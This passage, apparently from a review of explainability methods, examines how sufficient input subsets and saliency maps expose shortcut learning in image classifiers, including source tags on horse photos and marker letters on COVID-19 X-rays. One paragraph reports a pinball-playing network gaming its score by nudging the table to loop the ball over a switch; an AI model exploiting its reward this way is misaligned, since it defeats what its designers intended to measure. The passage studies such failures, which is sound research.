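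A few pixels on a blank surface also look nothing like a training photograph, so a network's response to them may not reflect how it classifies ordinary images. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the size of a set partly measures how well a network tolerates masking. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) blurs the surroundings instead of blanking them out, and keeps whole regions of similar colour that together must preserve at least 90% of the original score. Blurred images are closer to ordinary photographs, but they still show the main colours of the background, so a patch of hide that passes this test might be enough only in front of a blurred green field.

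### Training new networks on the chosen pixels

Carter and colleagues also argued that the chosen pixels contain real information about the class, and don't merely provoke an odd response from one network. They reduced every CIFAR-10 training image to its chosen 5% of pixels, trained new networks on the reduced images, and tested them on test images reduced in the same way. A new ResNet18 reached 95.0% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for full images. A ResNet18 trained and tested on a random 5% of pixels reached 51.3%.

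They also trained networks of one design on pixels chosen by networks of another design. The table gives the accuracy of these networks on the chosen 5% of pixels.

| Design that chose the pixels | Its average accuracy on full images (%) | New ResNet20 (%) | New ResNet18 (%) | New VGG16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 92.1 | 92.6 | 92.6 |

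Carter and colleagues take this as evidence that the chosen pixels are informative for any network design, but the accuracy in each row stays close to that of the network that chose the pixels, whichever network learned from them. A ResNet20 reached 92.5% when trained on full images and 94.9% when trained on pixels that a ResNet18 had chosen. On noisy, blurred and otherwise corrupted images, its accuracy rose from 69.4% to 75.1%, which was the ResNet18's own score on full corrupted images. Removing 95% of an image is unlikely to make a ResNet20 better at recognising objects, so the choice of pixels more plausibly conveyed the ResNet18's prediction.

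### Class information in the choice of pixels

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) shows how the choice of which pixels to mask can reveal the class. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, and a program masks the pixels that matter most. A new network can then solve the task from the position of the masked area, without any of the object's pixels.

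They describe the effect with mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the class, M the mask (the record of which pixels are hidden) and x′ the masked image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The first term on the right is the information about the class in the visible pixels once the mask is known, and the second is the information about the class in the mask itself. The third is the information about the class that the mask would add if the masked image were already known. If the hidden pixels all have one fixed value, a network can infer the mask from the masked image, so the third term is close to zero and the mask's information counts in full. Carter and colleagues set the hidden pixels to zero, which meets this condition.

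Rong and colleagues measured how much class information masks leak by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks alone, with no pixel values. The model reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. The masks came from saliency methods, so this figure doesn't apply directly to sufficient subsets. Some of the leaked information may also be legitimate shape information, because a mask of the most important pixels can trace the object's outline.

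In *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery*, Zhmoginov, Fischer and Sandler (2019) trained one network to mask images and another to classify what remained. Each image contained a handwritten digit and four solid rectangles. The masks often left parts of the rectangles visible and hid the digit, yet the classifier was right about 99% of the time. When they randomly uncovered more of the images, its accuracy fell to about 33% for some digits. The two networks had trained together, so they could develop a shared code. Carter and colleagues instead searched with a fixed network, but a new network can still learn any regularity that a search of this kind produces.

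In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the choice of pixels could leak the label. There are more than 10⁸⁶ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, and only ten classes to distinguish. Carter and colleagues tried to keep the true label out of the choice by searching for pixels that supported the network's predicted class. But the prediction was right about 95% of the time, so a new network that only recovered the prediction from the choice of pixels would also score about 95%.

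Choosing the pixels instead of taking them at random raises the result by 44 points, from 51.3% to 95.0%. Leakage could explain all of this difference, but this is an inference, because Carter and colleagues did not train a network on the masks alone. Such a test would show how much the pixels' positions contribute, but it could miss leakage through colour, because a search for "airplane" can keep the few blue pixels in a mostly grey image. Rong and colleagues suggest making the mask harder to read by filling each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Repeating the experiment with this filling would be another useful check.

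The original network had processed every pixel of each test image before the program decided which ones to keep, so the retraining result doesn't show that 5% of an image is enough to classify it with 95% accuracy. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) makes the related objection that retraining changes the model the experimenter wants to explain. The ResNet18s that Carter and colleagues trained on chosen pixels scored only 21% on full images. As Carter and colleagues point out, full images were unlike anything in their training, but the low score also means that these networks are poor evidence of how an ordinary ResNet18 classifies a photograph.

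Selection made less difference on ImageNet. An Inception v3 trained and tested on the chosen 10% of pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, and one trained and tested on a random 10% reached 64.5%. A random 10% of a 299-by-299 photograph has about as many pixels as a full 95-by-95 image, so it can still give a fair impression of the scene. When the correct label only had to be among the top five predictions, random pixels did slightly better than chosen ones (85.4% against 83.7%). This may be because the chosen pixels mostly convey the first network's top prediction and little about the alternatives.

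Leakage into new networks cannot explain the original networks' results, because the original networks had never trained on masked images. Inception v3 classifies a few scattered pixels with 90% confidence, which is a weakness whether or not it uses the same pixels in ordinary photographs.

### What the size of a subset indicates

On CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues found that misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones at every threshold they tried. The networks were less confident about the misclassified images, so they would normally need more pixels to reach the threshold. Carter and colleagues therefore suggest that overinterpretation contributes to errors. Kelly and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet, where the subsets for misclassified images were larger by about 2.6% of the image area. The studies used different datasets, searches and definitions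 of sufficiency, and any of these could explain the disagreement.

The size of the subset also depends on how confident the network is in general. When Carter and colleagues rescaled a ResNet18's outputs so that its confidence better matched its accuracy, the average subset grew from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image.

The paper recommends two ways to reduce overinterpretation, both of which produced larger subsets. One is to average the outputs of several networks. A subset that is enough for one network to classify confidently is rarely enough for another, so the average is confident only when the subset contains evidence for several of them. The subsets would therefore be larger even if every network used poor evidence. The other is input dropout, which blanks out a random 20% of the pixels during both training and testing. It lowered the ResNet18's accuracy on ordinary images from 95.2% to 94.2%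 but raised it on corrupted images from 75.1% to 80.4%. This gain in robustness is valuable, but it may come from training on damaged images rather than from a switch to more meaningful features.

A small subset is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. criticaldata's software tool *SIS (Sufficient Input Subsets)* searches the numbers a network uses internally to represent an image, rather than the pixels. Its documentation describes a small average subset size as a possible warning sign, but a network that represented the intended feature cleanly in one of those numbers would also have a small subset. The documentation more reasonably describes the signal as stronger when the same numbers also distinguish between groups in the data.

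### Background, texture and shape

If all the pixels in a sufficient subset lie outside the object, the classifier can produce the label without any pixels from the object, at least when the rest of the image is blank. The subset can suggest a specific cue, such as bamboo for "giant panda", which an experimenter can then add to or remove from ordinary photographs. It doesn't show how often the cue decides the label when the panda is visible too. The background swaps by Xiao and colleagues are better evidence for that.

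Scattered pixels reveal much less about texture and shape, because masking most of a pixel's neighbours destroys both surface patterns and contours. If the search keeps a pixel on the rim of a plate, the network may be responding to the pixel's colour, its position, its place on a curve, or the artificial edge between the pixel and the blank area around it. Searches that keep whole patches or regions avoid this problem, but they don't separate texture from local shape.

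The method can show whether a classifier relies on local or global shape when the images have little texture. Carter and colleagues (2018) compared two networks that recognised handwritten digits about equally well. For the digit 4, the CNN's subsets were mostly connected strokes covering a small part of the digit, while the fully connected network's subsets were spread over the whole digit. Carter and colleagues concluded that the CNN would more easily mistake a character with some of the same strokes for a 4.

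## Saliency maps and the shortcuts they have exposed

If polar bears are the only animals photographed on snow in a dataset, a classifier can label every one of them correctly just by detecting snow. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), who give this example in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, suggest checking for this either by testing the classifier on bears without snow and snow without bears, or by computing a saliency map for an ordinary photograph. The map requires no new pictures and no prior suspicion about snow. The simplest kind takes one gradient calculation, compared with about 900 for the faster search for a sufficient subset.

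### Four ways to compute a map

Let f(x) be the classifier's output for the class of interest, either its probability or its score before softmax, and let xᵢ be one pixel value. The input gradient scores each pixel by the size of its derivative:

Mᵢ = |∂f(x)/∂xᵢ|.

Integrated gradients adds up such derivatives along a path. The path starts at a baseline image x′, often plain black, and fades in the photograph as α goes from 0 to 1:

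IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The pixel scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's outputs for the photograph and the baseline. But a pixel that equals the baseline always scores zero, so with a black baseline a black object appears to have no influence.

Grad-CAM uses the feature maps Fₖ of a late convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It weights each feature map by its average gradient over the n positions, adds the maps, and discards negative values:

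G(p) = max(0, Σₖ wₖFₖ(p)), where wₖ = (1/n) Σₚ ∂f/∂Fₖ(p).

The result is coarse because the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 has only 7 by 7 positions for a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, and the program enlarges this grid to cover the image.

Occlusion covers a region R and records how far the output falls:

O(R) = f(x) − f(x with R covered).

Dabkowski and Gal warn that covering part of an image with a green patch may add evidence for grass and so raise the probability of "giraffe". The size of the covered region also matters. In one of their photographs, part of a seal's face was enough for over 90% confidence, but removing the evidence for "seal" required covering a much larger area.

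### When the gradient almost vanishes

These methods can disagree even on the two-cue model introduced earlier, which gives shape a weight of 3 and texture a weight of 4. The image has the shape and texture of class A, and the baseline has neither cue. The model assigns A a probability of 0.9991 on the image and 0.5 on the baseline.

| Cue | Gradient | Occlusion | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
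| Texture | 0.0036 | 0.0465 | 0.2852 |
| Shape | 0.0027 | 0.0171 | 0.2139 |

Together, the two cues raise the probability by 0.4991, yet both gradients are close to zero because the probability can hardly rise further. Occluding one cue at a time also gives small values, since the other cue keeps the probability high. Only integrated gradients accounts for the full 0.4991, because its path passes through faint versions of the image, where the gradients are still large.

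Taking the gradient of the score before softmax would solve the problem here, giving 4 and 3, but it doesn't help if the saturation occurs inside the network. Suppose the score is 10 · min(1, s + t), so that either cue alone produces the maximum. With both present, the gradient and the occlusion value are zero for each cue, while integrated gradients assigns 5 to each.

### A source tag on horse photographs

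Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) reported the best-known shortcut found with saliency maps in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a neural network pretrained on ImageNet with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. A Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises local edge patterns in several areas of the image and feeds the summaries to a linear model. The two had almost the same average precision on horses, which measures how well a classifier ranks horse photographs above others (81.6% for the neural network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier).

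They computed the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output and passes it back through the model layer by layer. Each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among its inputs in proportion to their contributions zᵢⱼ:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ′ zᵢ′ⱼ) Rⱼ.

If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with relevance 8, LRP assigns them 6 and 2. The pixel scores add up to the output, so LRP, like integrated gradients, explains the output itself rather than its response to small changes. In networks that played the video game Breakout, LRP highlighted the ball, while gradient maps peaked beside it, where moving the ball would change the output most.

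The maps of horse photographs highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag there, a line of text crediting the website they came from, and nobody had noticed this in years of using the benchmark.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output barely changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse", even though the car was clearly visible. The classifier can't rely on the tag alone, since four fifths of the horse photographs don't have one. Many of those were taken at show-jumping events, and in those the maps often highlighted the hurdles.

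In the same study, the maps for a network that played a pinball video game highlighted a few high-scoring switches but not the flippers. The researchers had to watch recorded games to discover that the network was nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch indefinitely, because the maps did not show the nudging.

### Sorting many maps at once

Nobody can inspect thousands of maps closely, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to group similar ones. It shrinks all the maps for a class to one size and links each map to its nearest neighbours. If W records the links and the diagonal matrix D records how many each map has, the program calculates the eigenvalues of

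L = D − W.

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the program looks for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump. A person then examines the groups. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (2026), which describes tools for recreating this analysis, notes that the most informative way to group or display the maps depends on the problem.

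For horses, SpRAy found four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags in portrait-format pictures, and tags in landscape-format pictures. The tag probably formed two groups because SpRAy compares where relevance falls, and the tag's position or size differs between the two formats once the maps are resized to the same dimensions.

It also exposed a shortcut in the neural network. The developers had made photographs square by repeating the border pixels to fill the margins, which usually produced a uniform blue around aeroplanes. The network had learned to use these margins as evidence for "aeroplane". The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by eye. They confirmed it by filling the margins differently, which strongly affected the network's output. Both shortcuts were easy to find with maps because each occupied a separate region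 from the object, either a corner or a margin.

### Letters and shoulders on chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained and investigated similar networks in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). As was common practice, their first dataset combined 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19, all from one American hospital, with 408 COVID-19 X-rays collected from scientific publications and websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals.

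DeGrave and colleagues computed maps with Expected Gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines, in this case X-rays without COVID-19. Some maps correctly highlighted the lungs, but many also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, whose style differed between the sources, as well as arrows, image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

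They tested the letters' effect by swapping them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The swap raised the log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85 for the negative X-ray, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and lowered them by 5.63 for the positive one. Any edit might change a network's output, so they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Their p-values imply that four of these raised the negative X-ray's log odds more than the letters did, and that none lowered the positive X-ray's log odds as much.

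Shoulders tended to be higher in the positive X-rays. When the researchers moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, the log odds rose by 6.57, again a larger increase than almost all random patches produced. The map highlighted the shoulders only after the move, so the cue was their position in the frame, not just their presence.

To search more broadly, DeGrave and colleagues trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs, but also the letters and the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably gave the altered X-rays the opposite label. The researchers conclude that the networks altered most of the features the classifiers used. This conclusion is stronger than the result warrants, because the networks only had to alter enough features to change the label.

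Researchers tested some possible shortcuts without relying on saliency maps. They trained networks to predict a patient's sex and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or the reverse. These predictions remained accurate at new hospitals, so a COVID-19 classifier could use either property and still do well on outside data, though this doesn't prove that one did. A saliency map would be a poor way to check whether a classifier used the patient's sex, because no single region of an X-ray corresponds to it.

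### Where, but not what

In each of these cases, the map highlighted a region, and people worked out the cue by looking at it. This is easy when the region contains a line of text, but much harder when several cues share the same pixels, as an elephant's skin and outline do. We would expect a map centred on the elephant whether the network uses its skin, its outline or both.

The mathematics of the input gradient shows why. Suppose a pixel on the elephant affects both a measure of shape, s, and a measure of texture, t. By the chain rule,

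∂f/∂xᵢ = (∂f/∂s)(∂s/∂xᵢ) + (∂f/∂t)(∂t/∂xᵢ).

The map displays only the sum. A value of 0.7 could come entirely from shape, entirely from texture, or from 0.3 and 0.4.

It is hard to tell even from a fine map whether a network uses shape or texture. A network that uses shape should depend on the animal's outline and one that uses texture on its interior, but wrinkled skin has edges of its own, and the outline is also where skin meets background. Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded from maps that their neural network recognised boats by silhouette, while the Fisher vector classifier relied on the water. The claim about water is safer, because the water lies outside the boat. To confirm the claim about silhouettes, an experimenter would have to change the boat's surface without changing its outline, as the conflict images do for animals.

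Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) give a similar example in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. The map for a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, was strongest on the bird's head, particularly the black eye and a red stripe, but it did not show whether the colour or the shape of these features mattered. Maps for other birds almost always highlighted the head or upper body too, so location hardly distinguished the species.

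### Cues without a region of their own

Lapuschkin and colleagues measured the background's influence by dividing the average positive relevance outside the object's bounding box by the average inside it. In most classes, this ratio was much higher for the Fisher vector classifier than for the neural network. A ratio like this cannot measure the influence of blur, a colour cast or lighting, because these affect the object and the background alike.

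Saliency maps also make cues that are spread across an image look weak. Suppose a classifier's score is ten times the average brightness of a 224-by-224 image plus ten times the average brightness of a tag that covers 200 pixels. The two cues have equal weight, but the gradient for overall brightness is spread over 50,176 pixels at 0.0002 each, while the gradient for the tag is 0.05 per pixel, about 250 times as high. The heat map would show a bright tag on an apparently blank image. Sharpness causes a different problem. It is most apparent at edges, so the map of a network that measures sharpness could resemble the map of one that recognises outlines.

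*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* shows that such cues occur in practice. Its "detectives" are networks, each trained to respond to one suspected shortcut, such as sharpness. If a detective can tell positive from negative X-rays in a dataset, a classifier trained on that dataset could use the same shortcut. The detectives revealed differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative X-rays in COVIDx, a widely available collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The method requires a list of suspected shortcuts, and it tests whether they are present in the dataset, not whether a particular classifier has learned them.

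Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) compared localised and diffuse cues in *Ensuring medical AI safety*. They planted a shortcut in one class of each dataset: a microscope-like black circle around melanomas; a timestamp on images of diseased digestive tracts; and extra brightness in X-rays of enlarged hearts. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet50 classifiers on images without the cue and on images from all classes with the cue added. The last column gives accuracy on the second test after the classifiers were retrained to be less sensitive to the cue.

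| Planted cue | Without cue (%) | Cue in all classes (%) | Cue in all classes, retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black circle | 87 | 28 | 76 |
| Timestamp | 97 | 62 | 96 |
| Brightness | 81 | 44 | 79 |

Although the brightness cue was not confined to one part of the image, it lowered accuracy by 37 points, about as much as the timestamp (35) but less than the black circle (59). Another retraining method needs a mask showing where the cue is, so the researchers could not use it for brightness. The method in the table instead uses a concept activation vector, which is a direction h in the network's internal activations a(x) that separates images with the cue from images without it. The product h · a(x) measures how strongly the cue is present in an image, wherever it lies. Finding this direction requires labelled examples, so someone must already know about the cue.

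The maps were also a poor measure of how much the retraining had achieved. With the black circle, accuracy rose by 48 points, but the share of relevance in the circle's region fell only from 55% to 42%. Some of the remaining 42% may reflect the region's size.

### Methods that try to identify the cue

Researchers can investigate what a network used by grouping explanations of its decisions by internal features instead of by pixels. Pahde and colleagues tried both on a network that classified skin lesions. Grouping the pixel maps revealed a black circle that was always in the same place, but not rulers, which dermatologists lay beside lesions at varying positions. Grouping the images by the relevance of the network's internal channels revealed both. It also detected brightness that had been added deliberately, which was not clearly visible when the researchers grouped the channels instead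 of the images. These methods mainly detect unusual groups, so they can miss a shortcut that the network uses most of the time. A specialist still has to decide whether a group represents a shortcut or a valid but rare sign of disease.

*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarises many saliency maps by labelled image segment, such as sky or road, rather than by position, so it can identify a cue that appears in different places across images. The method revealed shortcuts that hardly affected accuracy. However, the total score for a segment such as "elephant" doesn't separate the contribution of the skin from that of the outline.

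Concept-based attribution tries to separate cues within a region. Concept Relevance Propagation, developed by Achtibat and colleagues, runs LRP's backward pass through one internal channel at a time. This gives each channel its own map and total contribution, whereas an ordinary map merges all the channels. To interpret a channel, a person looks at the image patches for which it was most relevant. For the northern flicker, the researchers named channels "dots", "red spot" and "black eyes". The dotted texture of the plumage contributed most, even though the ordinary map was strongest on the head. The researchers acknowledge that the names are their own interpretation of the patches. A channel named "dots" might also respond to the spacing or contrast of the marks, which one could test by repainting the plumage.

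*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) automates more of this by finding concepts for each class without manual labels and mapping where each one appears and how it contributes. It reports better results than earlier methods on tests of faithfulness, segmentation and concept quality. The segmentation results are the least relevant to shortcuts, because those tests score a map by how well it covers the object, and an accurate map of a classifier that detects polar bears by the snow around them would score poorly.

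*Show and Tell* (2025) builds a classifier that computes its output from a small number of named concepts and can display a heat map for each. The explanation is therefore part of the calculation, but it describes this new classifier, not the one an experimenter may have wanted to investigate. A fixed list of concepts can also omit the cue that matters, such as a source tag.

Automatically discovered concepts may not describe what the network actually computes. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested this by trying to predict a network's outputs for all classes from the concepts and their stated importance. They used a simple linear formula, reasoning that a person reading the explanation has to make the same connection mentally. Earlier tests used more complex formulas, ignored the stated importance, and failed the basic check that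 replacing the concepts with random ones should lower the score. Under the stricter test, many visually convincing explanations were unfaithful. A plausible label such as "dotted texture" is therefore still a hypothesis about the classifier, and needs the same kind of test as the source tag and the letters on the X-rays.

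## Controlled tests of saliency maps

Saliency maps led people to two real shortcuts, the source tag on the horse photographs and the letters on the X-rays. We can't tell from these examples how often maps miss a shortcut, because shortcuts that go unnoticed aren't reported, or how often maps highlight a cue that the model ignores. Measuring either rate requires models whose reliance on a cue is already known.

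A planted shortcut supplies this ground truth. An experimenter adds a cue, such as a text tag, to the training images of one class, trains a network on them, and confirms that adding the tag to other images changes the output. A normal network, trained without the tag, serves as a comparison. Let h be the fraction of tag-reliant networks whose maps highlight the tag, and a the fraction of normal networks whose maps do so. When a map highlights the tag, the odds that the network relies on it change as follows:

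odds after the map = odds before the map × h / a.

If saliency maps have a hit rate of h = 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of a = 0.1, a map that flags a shortcut raises the odds that the model uses it ninefold. If a is 0.8 instead, the odds rise by only an eighth, even though the maps still flag 90% of the shortcuts that models use.

### Randomising the weights or the labels

A simpler test needs no planted cue. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced trained weights with random ones, either in a single layer or cumulatively from the output layer down to the input. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels.

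Input gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, gave almost the same map however many layers were random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. The guided maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a network nor training data. People tend to find such maps convincing because they expect the evidence to be at an object's edges.

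As the layers of an Inception v3 network were randomised, the positive and negative scores from integrated gradients for an image of a bird were scrambled almost at once, but the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of layers. The method multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the image's own structure appears in the map.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking saliency methods by this test. The test gives higher scores to maps that change more, and maps of pure noise change as much as any. Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers intact. The network can be written as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the intact lower layers and g is the randomised upper layers. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, no choice of g can make the output depend on it, so a faithful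 map should leave that pixel blank before and after randomisation.

Binder and colleagues also compared the methods with an occlusion test, which checks whether covering high-scoring regions changes the output. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation clearly outperformed input gradients and integrated gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomisation test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on how the experimenter randomises the weights.

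These are good reasons not to use the test to rank saliency methods. But the argument about intact layers doesn't apply to guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. A method can also pass the test and still fail to highlight the cue that matters, because passing only requires that its maps change with the network.

### A tag, a stripe and a blurred background

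In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays (12,282 training images in five age groups), grading arthritis from knee X-rays (5,778 images in five grades), and telling ten dog breeds apart. The shortcut was a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background, and it appeared with only one class. They used a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50.

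To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes:

spurious score = P(output switches to the cue's class when the cue is added).

They counted a network as a shortcut model if this score exceeded 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

The tests covered three kinds of explanation. The first was saliency maps, made with input gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The second, TCAV, uses concept activation vectors to measure how strongly a class score responds to concepts that the user names. The third, influence functions, ranks the training images by how much each affected the network's loss on a test image.

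The researchers compared the saliency maps using a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. They counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. The table gives their results for input gradients and guided backpropagation. The "ideal map" marks only the cue.

| Maps compared | Gradient: hand | Gradient: knee | Gradient: dogs | Guided: hand | Guided: knee | Guided: dogs |
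|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged images, and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Shortcut and normal models, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Normal model on tagged images, and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Shortcut model on blurred images, and ideal map | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

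### Missing a cue that nobody suspects

When the image contained the tag, the maps of shortcut models matched the ideal map moderately or well. They matched poorly for the blurred background, though by an uncertain amount. For hand X-rays, the four methods scored 0.13 to 0.21, but another list in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison.

The comparison on untagged images represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and has no tagged image to inspect. If the shortcut model's maps look like a normal model's, this user can't detect the shortcut from them. Guided backpropagation produced fairly similar maps. The other three methods scored only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale, yet Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reveals an unknown tag. They may be right, because noisy maps can differ without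 revealing a tag that isn't in the image. But the scores don't establish this without a comparison between the maps of two normal models trained from different starting weights, which the paper's tables don't include.

When the researchers tested for the shortcut concepts by name, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only clinical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores gave no significant sign of a shortcut. A related method, ACE, looks for concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. Its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

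For a shortcut model, more of the training images that influence functions ranked highest contained the cue, as long as the test image contained it too. A common quality check measures the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the same class as the test image. This share was higher for shortcut models, so the check could give a user false confidence.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to assess dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated whether they would recommend a model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One group received an explicit warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

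| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the shortcut model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning. That is correct if "effective" means that people reject the model, but the explanations did make people more doubtful of it. Without a warning, the shortcut model's median fell from 4 with no explanation to 3 with any of the three, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. The normal model's median stayed at 4 with SmoothGrad and TCAV.

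### Highlighting a cue that the model ignores

False alarms are also a problem, even for users who know exactly where to look. On dog photographs, the gradient maps of normal models matched the ideal tag map slightly better (0.76) than those of shortcut models (0.71). Across all four methods and three tasks, relying on the tag raised the match by 0.08 on average and by 0.21 at most. Some of the match may come from blank areas that the maps share, but that would not make the two kinds of model easier to distinguish.

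Guided backpropagation matched the tag most closely for shortcut models in every task, and also for normal ones. This is expected, because the method resembles an edge detector and printed letters have sharp edges. TCAV was less prone to false alarms and didn't indicate that normal models relied on the tag.

*Feature salience* (2026) found the same problem with a watermark on photographs of cats and dogs. It compared models trained with the watermark mostly on one class, with the watermark balanced between the classes, and with no watermark. All five attribution methods clearly highlighted the watermark in a test image, whichever model they explained. An edge filter, which uses no model, also gave the watermark's pixels much more weight when the watermark was present. A saliency map is therefore most likely to reveal a model's reliance on a cue when the cue is conspicuous, but it is also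 most likely to suggest such reliance falsely in that case.

### Replacing the person with a classifier

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more favourable conclusion by testing instead whether explanations contain any information about a shortcut, even if people can't see it. They trained 100 networks that relied on a planted cue and 100 that didn't, all on simple computer-drawn shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart, using explanations from 70 networks in each group. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 30 in each group, where guessing gives 0.5.

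The score has a basis in information theory. For an ideal classifier, the average loss in bits would be

loss = 1 − D,

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. It is 0 if the sets have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers fell short of this ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

The table gives the scores for integrated gradients on the dSprites and 3dshapes datasets. "Unrelated images" don't contain the cue and belong to classes that never appeared with it in training.

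| Planted cue | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square in the corner | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vertical stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier was almost always right even about unrelated images, and the maps for those images showed no sign of a shortcut that a person could recognise. This fits the weak similarity that Adebayo and colleagues found between gradient maps on untagged images. Their index can also be misleading in the other direction. When Cardozo and colleagues constructed artificial heat maps, pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue comparison and ideal maps scored 1.000. The divergence scores were 0.51 for noise and 0.82 for ideal maps.

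But the cue was "unknown" only in a limited sense, because the classifier had learned from 140 networks, each labelled by whether it relied on that cue. A developer with one suspect model has no such collection, and would need to know the cue already to build one. The classifier might also respond to a side effect of training on altered images, such as fainter maps overall, which wouldn't identify the cue. A harder test would be to train the classifier on networks that use the square and test it on networks that use the stripe.

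### What an attribution score cannot settle

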